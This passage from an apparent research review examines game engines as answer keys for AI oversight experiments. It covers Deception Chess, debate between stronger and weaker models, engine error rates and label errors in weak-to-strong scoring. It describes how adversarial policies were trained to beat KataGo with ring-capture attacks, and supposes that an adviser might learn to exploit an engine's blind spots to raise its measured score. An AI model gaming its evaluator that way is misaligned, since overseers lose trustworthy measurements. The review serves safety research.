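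Scoring by move would also have treated the first Deception Chess game more fairly. It would have credited Alex for his choice on move 21, even though he took a liar's advice, but not for his opponent's later mistakes. However, the engine's score assumes strong play afterwards, so a weak player may be better off with a simpler move than with the best one. The Lichess curve also describes games between much stronger players than Alex. Miller and colleagues point out that some positions with the same theoretical result are far harder for a human to play than others, so a good adviser has to know people as well as chess.

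### Choosing between two engines

Choosing between advisers can be difficult even when none of them lie. One LessWrong commenter proposed giving a player two engines of unequal strength without revealing which is stronger. The player would first play a series of games with each engine separately to establish a rating for each partnership, then play with both. A player who can tell which engine is stronger should end up close to the higher rating. The player could see only the engines' top moves and scores, or also their planned lines, or use the engines freely. The commenter suggested measuring this baseline before studying deception, but did not run the experiment.

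The commenter's own estimate suggests that a single move is weak evidence of which engine is stronger. Human and computer ratings run from about 800 to 3500, and a 300-point gap means the stronger side scores about 85%. Suppose a game is the sum of 30 independent moves. The stronger side's advantage then grows 30-fold over a game, while the random variation grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5. A 300-point gap over a whole game is therefore like a 55-point gap on one move, and the better engine's suggestion would come out ahead only about 58% of the time, even if the judge made no mistakes.

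In real chess, two strong engines suggest equally good moves in most positions and differ in only a few critical ones. As both engines improve, these positions become rarer and the mistakes in them harder for a person to see. The commenter also suspected that players would side with the weaker engine because it plays more like them. Both effects probably make the choice between engines harder as the engines get further above the judge's level, even if the gap between the two stays the same.

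The commenter asked whether it is easier to tell 1800 from 2100 or 2700 from 3300. Free use of the engines could reverse the answer, making the second pair easier to tell apart. That pair is 600 points apart, so the stronger engine should score about 97% against the weaker, and someone who knows only the rules could identify it from a few games. Whether a judge can run such trials may matter more than how much stronger the advisers are than the judge.

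### People with helpful advisers

Several larger experiments gave people advice that was not meant to harm them. Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?* summarizes a chess experiment by Renaud Foucart and Maya Jalloul in which most players stuck to their first idea. The weaker players lost the most by ignoring good advice, while the strongest players were the most willing to take advice when it helped them. Distrusting a better adviser can hurt players as much as trusting a liar, and an experiment with only dishonest advisers would not measure that harm.

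INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked the moment as critical, so players had to find the move themselves and had no suggestion to judge. In the rest, it gave no help. In a Leiden University thesis, Emmen (2015) gave people chess puzzles and computer assistants that never offered the best solution. How much people used an assistant was related to the kind of interaction it offered.

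An engine gives moves and scores but not the reasons for them, which a judge might want. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight language models to name a feature that becomes true after the engine's move but not after a weaker one. They then tested whether the feature separated good from bad continuations the model hadn't seen. Each model's score was its lowest accuracy across three groups of positions. When asked directly, the best model averaged 17%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3%. Fable 5 reached 30% with a method that first collects features common in winning positions.

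Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of these explanations. When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They may have disagreed partly because both explanations in some pairs were poor. Still, if titled players often disagree about which explanation is better, a novice has little basis for choosing between advisers by their explanations.

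The evidence for Go is limited. Press and Golubev also applied their method to Go, but only chess players judged the explanations. Neither Deception Chess nor the engine-choice proposal has a Go version with results.

Diplomacy, a board game that involves persuasion as well as moves, is a better-studied case. Seven players negotiate, then write their moves in secret and reveal them together. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues turned Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, into an adviser in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024). They ran 12 games with 41 people, some of whom barely knew the rules. Each turn, the software randomly gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither.

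| Players | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These figures understate the influence of the advice, since players often adopted part of a set of moves or reworded a message. In a regression that also controlled for experience and starting country, players did slightly worse than average on turns without advice, by about a twentieth of a point. They did best on turns with advice on both moves and messages, and badly on turns with advice on messages alone. That last result is plausible, because earlier work had found Cicero's moves near-optimal but its communication worse than people's. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was knocked out before the end, while three or four is typical.

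Assigning advice at random each turn makes the comparison fairer, but the regression may understate the effect of steady advice, because a novice who gets no advice on one turn still has the position that earlier advice helped to build. Gu and colleagues also measured points gained, not the quality of each move, so the other players' choices affect every score.

### AI judges and answers that a program can check

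Language models can replace the human judge, which makes it practical to run hundreds of trials. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger ones on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Test cases determined whether a program was correct, and a puzzle answer had to match a hidden grid exactly.

In the baseline, known as *consultancy*, a strong model answers the problem and argues for its answer, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. In the debate version, the judge also hears a critic, who may agree or disagree. Neither speaker is told to mislead the judge or defend a view it doesn't hold, though either may be mistaken.

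Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, $FP$ the times it gave it wrongly, and $FN$ the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 75% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 scores are 0.86 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

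In the table below, the gain is the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct, first in consultancy and then in debate.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone | Gain | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
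| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

Debate helped in three pairings, mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that it matters both that the critic has something to add and that the judge verifies it. Because these two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the experiment can't show whether one would be enough.

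Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who heard only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who heard the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the code tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't provide the same benefit, so the benefit came from an independent check rather than from more text.

Debate worked well in the logic puzzles, even though they had the largest gaps in ability between debater and judge. This seems to contradict the expectation that judging gets harder as the gap widens. But these judges could test a claimed rule against the visible examples, much as a chess player can check a short tactical line, and no adviser was trying to fool them. Elasky and colleagues cite an earlier study of four oversight games, including debate, in which overseers succeeded less often as the systems they oversaw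 grew stronger.

They recommend testing whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before anyone relies on debate. Test cases and hidden grids make the first test possible for code and puzzles. Research proposals, one of the uses they have in mind, have no such answer key, so people would have to assume that a critic that outperforms the judge on code also does so on proposals.

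## Errors in game engines and how they are found

An engine can win games just by making fewer mistakes than its opponents, but a label oracle has to be right about the particular positions it labels. *Perfect play* means never making a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. An engine can beat every human and still be far from perfect play.

In an early example, the two best programs for the board game awari, Marvin and Softwari, were considered almost perfect until researchers solved the game and compared the programs with the solution. According to *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), Marvin played a correct move in only 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%.

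Nobody has solved chess, but match results prove that its best engines make mistakes. Stockfish's developers test new versions in pairs of games, with the two programs playing the same opening once as each color. A perfect player can't lose such a pair, because it scores at least the opening's value to White when playing White and concedes no more than that when playing Black. In Stockfish's tests, version 18 won four times as many pairs against version 17 as it lost. Since each version lost some pairs, each made mistakes that the other exploited, though the results don't show which moves were wrong.

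An engine's loss from a bad starting position is weaker evidence that it made an error. In 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional Go player, beat KataGo 2–1. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he had extra time and a two-stone handicap because humans can no longer compete with top engines on even terms. A two-stone handicap probably puts the engine in a losing position from the start, so even a perfect player could have lost this match.

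### Comparison with exact solutions

Tablebases let researchers count an engine's mistakes directly. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on nine types of ending with three or four pieces. They used every position in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so winning slowly was not a mistake.

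The table gives the results for the four-piece endings. The side named first has the pieces listed before "against".

| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king and pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| King and pawn against king and rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| King and pawn against king and queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
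| King and queen against king and rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| King and queen against king and queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| King and rook against king and rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |

In the three-piece endings, Leela made five mistakes without search and none with it. Across all nine types of ending, Leela made 714 mistakes in 20.7 million positions when searching with 400 simulations, or about one in 29,000.

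Leela's error rate tended to be higher for rarer types of position. Only 3.4% of queen-against-rook positions are draws, and Leela without search got 2% of those wrong, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to the result, and the network tended to err more often in groups with fewer positions. Because this error is systematic, a researcher who collects unusual positions to make a test harder is also likely to collect more wrong labels.

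More search usually corrects the network, but sometimes only after thousands of simulations. In one of the study's positions, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela's network gave the drawing move a value of 0.91 and the better-rated winning move 0.85, and its policy also ranked the drawing move first. Because the search averages its evaluations, Leela took about 12,000 simulations to overcome the mistaken estimate and switch to a winning move. In another position, the policy ranked the winning pawn move first, but the search preferred a drawing king move up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the pawn move at about 2,700, so a label from a short search would have been worse than one from no search.

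Sadmine and colleagues also tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela without search. Stockfish spoiled 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela spoiled 1.32% and 1.07%. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, the figures rose to 9.6% for Stockfish and 4.6% for Leela. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Stockfish rarely failed to win, but in 87% of the positions where it did, the pawn was under attack, and human players seldom miss the chance to take an opponent's last pawn.

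These settings are much weaker than the ones researchers use to produce labels. Neither study searched more than 1,600 positions per move in its main tests, a small fraction of the budgets used for ChessBench and the Lichess puzzles. Sadmine and colleagues also set Stockfish to a rating of 2850. The rating option is designed to weaken the engine's play, so if it was active, it caused some of the mistakes. An engine with a normal search budget should do far better in these endings, and with a tablebase it makes no mistakes in them.

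The results may still understate how often engines err in other positions. With four pieces on the board, a modest search can often follow a win to the end of the game. It can't do this from a middlegame with 25 pieces, and nobody can measure an engine's error rate there because no table covers those positions.

Smaller games let researchers check an engine from the first move to the last. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used AlphaZero's method to train agents to play Connect Four and Chomp, then checked their moves against exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left square loses.

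In Connect Four, the agent chose a best move 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. The solver ranks fast wins above slow ones and slow losses above fast ones, so a slower win may have counted as a mistake. But the agent also gave up winning positions. In Chomp, it chose a winning move 60.9% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board.

On square Chomp boards, the same kind of agent made no mistakes in the games that Kong and colleagues recorded. The difference is probably due to a simple strategy available on square boards. The first player can take the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. This strategy does not work on non-square boards. An engine's perfect record on one family of positions can therefore depend on a regularity that similar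 positions lack, as with the maze network that failed once mazes had loops.

Kong and colleagues then added the solver's moves to the training. On the 10×11 board, all 60 games became perfect, but from random starting positions the agent still found a winning move in only 29 of 35 cases. The original Connect Four agent also did worse from random positions, at 33 of 56. An engine is likely to be most reliable in positions that arise from its own play, but researchers often want labels for other positions. These rates apply to agents trained for this study, and the rates for Stockfish or KataGo could be very different.

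### Contradictions between scores

Where no exact solution exists, a researcher can look for positions that must have the same value and check whether the engine scores them alike. If the correct value of both is $v$ and the engine gives them scores $a$ and $b$, then

$$|a-b| \le |a-v| + |b-v|$$

so at least one of the two scores is wrong by at least half the difference between them. The check gives a minimum size for the error without anyone knowing $v$.

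Fluri and colleagues applied four checks of this kind to Leela with 400 simulations. Leela's scores range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Check | Pairs or sets tested | Difference above 0.1 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move the engine recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
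| Swap the two sides' pieces | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others. Its positions were artificial, because boards without pawns are rare in master games. Fluri and colleagues also put each position through seven rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference. The last row probably makes Leela look better than it is. Programs with AlphaZero's design, such as Leela, give their network the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so swapping the sides leaves the input almost unchanged.

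A difference between an engine's scores before and after a move can also mean that the move was bad. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now threaten checkmate.

More search reduced the contradictions slowly. Raising the number of simulations from 400 to 3,200 cut the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the difference. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to

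$$\text{failures} \propto (\text{simulations})^{-k}, \qquad k \approx 0.53 \text{ to } 0.91$$

If the trend continued, a hundredfold reduction would take between 160 and 6,100 times as much search. That is practical for a few thousand test positions but would take a lot of compute for a training set the size of ChessBench.

These rates also depend on the search method. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that have produced the largest contradictions so far, and found up to nine times as many serious failures as with random positions. It found fewer small differences than random sampling did because it was optimizing for large ones. An engine that rarely fails on random positions may therefore still give a fair number of bad labels on positions selected by a person or a training process.

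### The dispute over Stockfish

In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez and colleagues (2023) ran similar checks on Stockfish 15 and reported many violations. In software engineering, metamorphic testing means checking that related inputs give suitably related outputs. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the violations but concluded that the method isn't yet effective at finding faults in Stockfish.

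Both studies allowed for small differences. Two scores $x$ and $y$, in centipawns, counted as a violation only if

$$\frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|} > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |x-y| > \varepsilon$$

Scores of 50 and 150 are 100 centipawns apart, as are 1,000 and 1,100, but the relative difference is 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.05 for the second. Using the relative difference keeps the test from flagging disagreements about how far ahead a winning player is. In the reproduction, 30.9% of positions failed the color-swap check at strict settings ($\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 10$), and 10.5% failed at the loosest settings ($\delta = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 100$).

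The original study used a search depth of 10, which is five moves by each side, and a collection with many random positions, endings and checkmate problems. On that collection, violations of the color-swap check became more common at depths 15 and 20, and other checks improved by only about two percentage points, although Martin and colleagues had expected deeper searches to remove most of the violations. By contrast, in 21,000 positions from games on Lichess, violations of one reflection check at depth 20 averaged 3.4% over the range of settings and were close to zero for differences above 30 centipawns.

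Martin and colleagues also traced the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves before searching them. Reflecting the board changes that order. The branches that alpha-beta search skips depend on the order, so the program can examine different lines on the two boards. When Martin and colleagues modified the program to list the moves in matching order on both boards, most of the differences vanished. They call the effect a feature of the search, not a bug.

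When an engine gives equivalent positions different scores, at least one score is wrong as a label, whatever the reason for the difference. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. With the colors swapped, it put the same side ahead by 2.17 pawns. Lichess's formula converts these scores to winning chances of 56% and 69%, a large difference for an experiment that measures how much a move reduces a player's winning chances. The two scores converged at greater depth, and in a sample of 200 realistic positions, Martin and colleagues always found a depth beyond which such inconsistencies stopped.

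These results support using deep searches on positions from real games. The support is weaker for experiments that place pieces at random or alter existing positions, because those positions resemble the original collection, where searching to depth 20 didn't help.

Researchers can also use the checks to screen an answer key. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether six language models scored rotated and reflected boards consistently. They kept a pair of boards only if Stockfish's scores for the two differed by at most 80 centipawns. Each language model scored the two boards within 300 centipawns of each other in at most 10.6% of the rotated pairs that passed, so errors in the engine can't explain the models' failures. Such a filter may remove the harder positions along with the bad labels.

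### Fortresses

An engine that makes the same error on both boards passes every consistency check. In chess, *fortresses* are a well-known source of such errors. A fortress is a position in which one side is far behind in material but holds a draw because the other side cannot break through. Every line the engine searches ends with the stronger side still ahead in material, so the evaluator may keep reporting an advantage even though the position is drawn.

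A small example has a white king on g5, a white bishop on e4, a white pawn on h5 and a lone black king on h8. White is ahead by a bishop and a pawn, which players count as about four pawns. A four-piece tablebase gives the position as a draw with either side to move, and the reason is simple enough to check by hand:

- White can win only by promoting the pawn on h8, so Black keeps the king on h8 or a square next to it.
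- The corner h8 is a dark square, and White's bishop moves only on light squares, so it can never attack the corner.
- White's king could guard h8 only from g7, h7 or g8. It can't go to any of these while Black's king is on h8 or next to it, because kings may not stand side by side.
- If White takes away all the squares around a king on h8, Black has no legal move and isn't in check. This is stalemate, which is also a draw.

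An evaluator that only counted material would score the position at +400 centipawns. Lichess's formula converts that to an 81% winning chance, but the expected score under perfect play is 50%. The evaluation would still be +400 after reflecting the board or playing White's best move, so none of Fluri and colleagues' checks would detect the error.

A modern engine with access to a tablebase gets this position right immediately. Tablebases don't cover fortresses with more than seven pieces, so they can't correct the engine's score there. A researcher who suspects that a position is such a fortress can let the engine play it out against itself. If the engine reports a winning advantage for 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, the game is a draw under the rules and the score is suspect. Playing out every test position this way takes far more computation than searching each one once.

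### Opponents trained to win

The most serious known errors came from programs built to beat one particular engine. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent, the *adversary*, against KataGo. Its training differed from ordinary self-play in three ways:

1. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It began with weak early versions and moved on to stronger ones with larger search budgets.
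2. When the adversary searched ahead, it chose its own moves with its own network and predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network.
3. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.

The first adversary exploited a loophole by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then repeated the training to produce a second adversary, which exploited a weakness in KataGo's judgment of the board.

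In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a group in the shape of a ring around a few of the adversary's stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often collapses just one move before the capture.

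The adversary beat the strongest KataGo network of 2022 in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour for a single move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary easily.

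A human can carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to build the rings himself by studying the adversary's games. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in over 90% of games, and won even after giving it nine handicap stones. A human professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat anyone.

### Three attempts at a defense

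KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a ring of stones. The new networks soon beat the old adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these networks would also withstand a new adversary, and tried two further defenses.

One defense was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, a copy of KataGo trained against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the improved copy. The other defense used a different type of network. Convolutional networks like KataGo's combine information from small neighborhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this leads them to evaluate a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. So Tseng and colleagues trained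 a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches 32,768 positions per move.

None of the three defenses held. The table also includes a figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organization FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
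|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

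The rows involve different adversaries with different amounts of training, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean KataGo got worse between December and May. The defenses did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

Most of the new attacks still used rings, but of a different size or with different stones inside. Humans find these variations equally easy to handle. The networks apparently learned to recognize the rings they had trained on rather than the general idea. In the one new kind of attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. That adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network when the network searched 512 positions per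 move, but it was less effective against larger searches.

KataGo has changed since then. Its May 2026 release notes describe experimental support for training transformers, and a major new transformer design followed. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that adopted the new networks, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against ring attacks. The result for the vision transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design fixes the problem, but that program was weaker and lacked KataGo's years of training on ring positions.

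Ordinary progress also keeps revealing old errors. KataGo's opening books for 9×9 Go store evaluations from very long searches. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most opening lines considered draws stayed that way in the new edition, but the evaluations of some other variations changed greatly from the 2024 edition. The older evaluations had already used far more search than is practical in most experiments.

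How much the ring attack affects labels depends on where the test positions come from. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, had used it to analyze their games, but no one had reported the weakness. Positions with a dangerous ring must therefore be rare in normal play, and a random sample of game positions would contain few labels spoiled by them. The danger is greater if the experiment optimizes something against the engine's score. For example, an adviser trained to make moves that KataGo rates highly might learn to steer toward positions that KataGo misjudges, which would raise its measured performance while its real performance fell.

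### Why agreement between engines can mislead

One way to check an engine's label is to compare it with a second engine's. This helps less when the two engines tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each engine answers 2% of yes-or-no questions incorrectly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04% of questions, and the error rate among answers they agree on is nearly 50 times lower than that of one engine alone. If half of each engine's errors come from a weakness they share, about 1% of the answers they agree on are wrong, so the second engine only halves the error rate.

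Go engines share a blind spot of this kind. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs by other teams. These rates are low, but the adversary was predicting its opponents' moves with a network other than their own, and any win is remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs. Human players have also beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai, by building the rings themselves.

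All these programs learned mainly by self-play or follow the same general design. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely cause of the weakness, since the vision transformer had it too. A program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never encounter a proper attack on a ring, so nothing in its training corrects the mistake. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has trained a comparably strong Go program by a very different method and attacked it in the same way. If it is right, a dozen self-play engines that all evaluate a ring as safe provide little more evidence than one.

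The evidence in chess is thinner. In Sadmine and colleagues' figures, Stockfish and Leela without search most often spoiled the same two kinds of position: draws with a queen against a rook, and draws with a bishop and knight against a pawn. The overlap need not come from training, since some positions leave so little room for error that any engine would struggle with them. Even so, the engines' mistakes are not independent. The newest Stockfish network learned from positions that Leela had scored, so it may be more similar to Leela than the version in that study.

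A check on an engine's score is more useful if it comes from a source that fails for different reasons than the engine does, even if that source is much weaker. A tablebase is one such source, and playing a position out tests the score against the rules of the game. An amateur Go player who counts the empty points around a ring of stones can foresee a capture that several superhuman engines have missed.

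## How label errors change a measured result

Every score in a weak-to-strong experiment comes from the same answer key, so a mistake in the key can change the scores of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. It may also change performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. That depends mainly on which models give the same wrong answer as the key.

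### Errors without a pattern

Take a yes-or-no task in which a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, and suppose the errors have nothing to do with how the models answer. A model with true accuracy $a$ agrees with a label either when both are right or when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

With $e = 0.05$, true accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 become measured accuracies of 0.59, 0.68 and 0.77. Each 10-point gap shrinks to 9 points, but PGR is still 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Subtracting one score from another cancels the added $e$, and the division cancels the factor $1-2e$. This holds for any other ratio of two differences, including the measures that start from the untrained student.

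In chess, a model that makes a mistake will seldom make the same one as the answer key. If it does so with probability $q$, the formula becomes

$$m = eq + a(1-e-eq)$$

When $q$ is near zero, every score is multiplied by $1-e$. PGR again stays the same if $q$ is the same for all three models.

Random errors still make gaps harder to measure, because they shrink the gaps while the sampling noise stays about the same. If 5% of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong, a researcher needs about 1.23 times as many test items to measure a gap equally well, since $1/0.9^2 \approx 1.23$. If 20% are wrong, it takes about 2.8 times as many.

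Errors in the ceiling model's training data can make the model itself worse. If they lower its true accuracy from 0.8 to 0.78 and leave the other two models unchanged, PGR rises from 0.5 to 0.56 even though the method has not improved.

### Errors that a model can learn

Burns and colleagues describe their weak supervisors' errors as "instance-dependent", meaning that they depend on the item, and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. An oracle's errors often depend on the item too. A chess engine that misjudges one fortress will probably misjudge similar ones, and a ceiling model trained on its labels can learn the same errors.

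Suppose 95% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are correct, and the models have the same accuracies as before on those items. On the other 5%, the supervisor and the student each agree with the wrong label 30% of the time. The ceiling model agrees with it 80% of the time because it has learned the oracle's mistakes.

| Model | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement with wrong labels | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
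|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% | 30% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Student | 70% | 30% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Ceiling model | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 77.0% |

Measured PGR is 9.5/21.5, or 0.44, while true PGR is 9.5/16.5, or 0.58. The student's lead over its supervisor is the same in both, but the ceiling model gets credit for mistakes that match the answer key, which makes the remaining gap look bigger than it is.

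If $r$ is the share of wrong labels that a model agrees with, then on a yes-or-no task

$$\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = e(2r-1)$$

In the example, this adds 3 points to the ceiling model's score and takes 2 points from each of the others.

The bias can also favor the method. In both chess experiments with language models, the researchers trained the weak supervisor on Lichess solutions, so a systematic error in the oracle's labels could pass through the supervisor to the student. If the student in the example agreed with 60% of the wrong labels instead of 30%, measured PGR would be 0.51 and true PGR would be 0.48.

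Even when nobody knows how the models behave on the wrong labels, the formula limits the error. Each score can be off by at most the label error rate $e$, so the gap between two models can be off by at most $2e$. This also holds for chess moves. With 5% wrong labels, a measured lead of 9.5 points could reflect anything from a true lead of 19.5 points to a deficit of half a point. These extremes are unlikely, but a lead smaller than $2e$ needs further evidence.

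### Students that outperform the oracle

When the oracle's label is wrong, a student who answers correctly loses the point. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect student would score 95%, while an exact copy of the oracle would score 100%.

The distortion can be much larger on a set of hard items. Suppose the oracle is right on 80% of them and the ceiling model copies it exactly. The weak supervisor is right on 60% and the student on 90%, and their errors are independent of the oracle's. Scored against the oracle's labels, the supervisor gets 56%, the student 74% and the ceiling model 100%. Measured PGR is 0.41, which looks mediocre, although the student is more accurate than the oracle and true PGR is 1.5.

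An average error rate for the whole test can hide this problem. An answer key with 5% errors overall might have 1% errors on the easiest 80% of items and 21% on the hardest 20%. A model that is right 90% of the time on both groups would score 89.2% on the easy items and 73.2% on the hard ones if its errors were independent of the key's. Someone testing easy-to-hard generalization would report a 16-point drop in accuracy, even though the model's true accuracy is the same on both groups.

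Even the cancellation in the random case no longer holds here. In this example, true gaps shrink by 2% on the easy items and by 42% on the hard ones. If a method's advantage is mostly on hard items, a PGR computed over the whole test underweights that advantage. Claims about supervision beyond human level concern the hardest items, so the relevant error rate is the one on those items.

### A second look at puzzle labels

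In its chess experiment, *Trust Functions* filtered a weak teacher's moves for those most likely to be correct. Of the moves that passed, 4.73% differed from the dataset's answer, which is about 2,365 moves in the filtered set of 50,000 puzzles.

The researchers used Stockfish to compare these moves with the dataset's answers. The engine often scored the teacher's move higher, and 66.1% of the disputed moves led to a winning mate. The researchers concluded that many of the apparent errors came from suboptimal answers in the dataset.

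Another possible explanation for at least part of this is the puzzle format. A mate-in-one puzzle on Lichess can have several solutions, but the dataset lists only one, and *Trust Functions* counted a move as correct only if it matched the listed one. A teacher that found a different checkmate was therefore marked wrong because the dataset's answer was incomplete, even though both moves were equally good.

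This could apply to many puzzles. Lichess's *Puzzle Themes* page lists 912,293 mates in one, about a seventh of the collection. The trust filter favors easy puzzles, which probably raises the share of mates in one. In longer puzzles, Lichess's "only move" rule should exclude a second move that forces mate.

This explanation doesn't fit the numbers perfectly. The disputed mates make up about 3.1% of the filtered set, but in Razlighi and colleagues' test positions, Stockfish 19 preferred a move other than the listed one only 0.2% of the time. Their test set gave hard puzzles much more weight, so it probably contained fewer mates in one, and the engine may have picked the listed mate in some puzzles that had several. The filter may also have selected for puzzles with several mates, since a teacher that has found a checkmate is likely to look trustworthy whichever one it plays. The format plausibly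 explains a good part of the 66.1%, but finding out how much would require counting the disputed puzzles that have Lichess's mate-in-one tag.

The higher Stockfish scores are weaker evidence against the dataset than they seem. Two moves that both give checkmate are equally good, so any difference between their scores comes from how a program turns checkmate into a number. When two non-mating moves are about equally good, small fluctuations in the search will put the teacher's move ahead roughly half the time. If alternatives really were better in many ordinary puzzles, Stockfish 19 would have disagreed with the listed answers more often.

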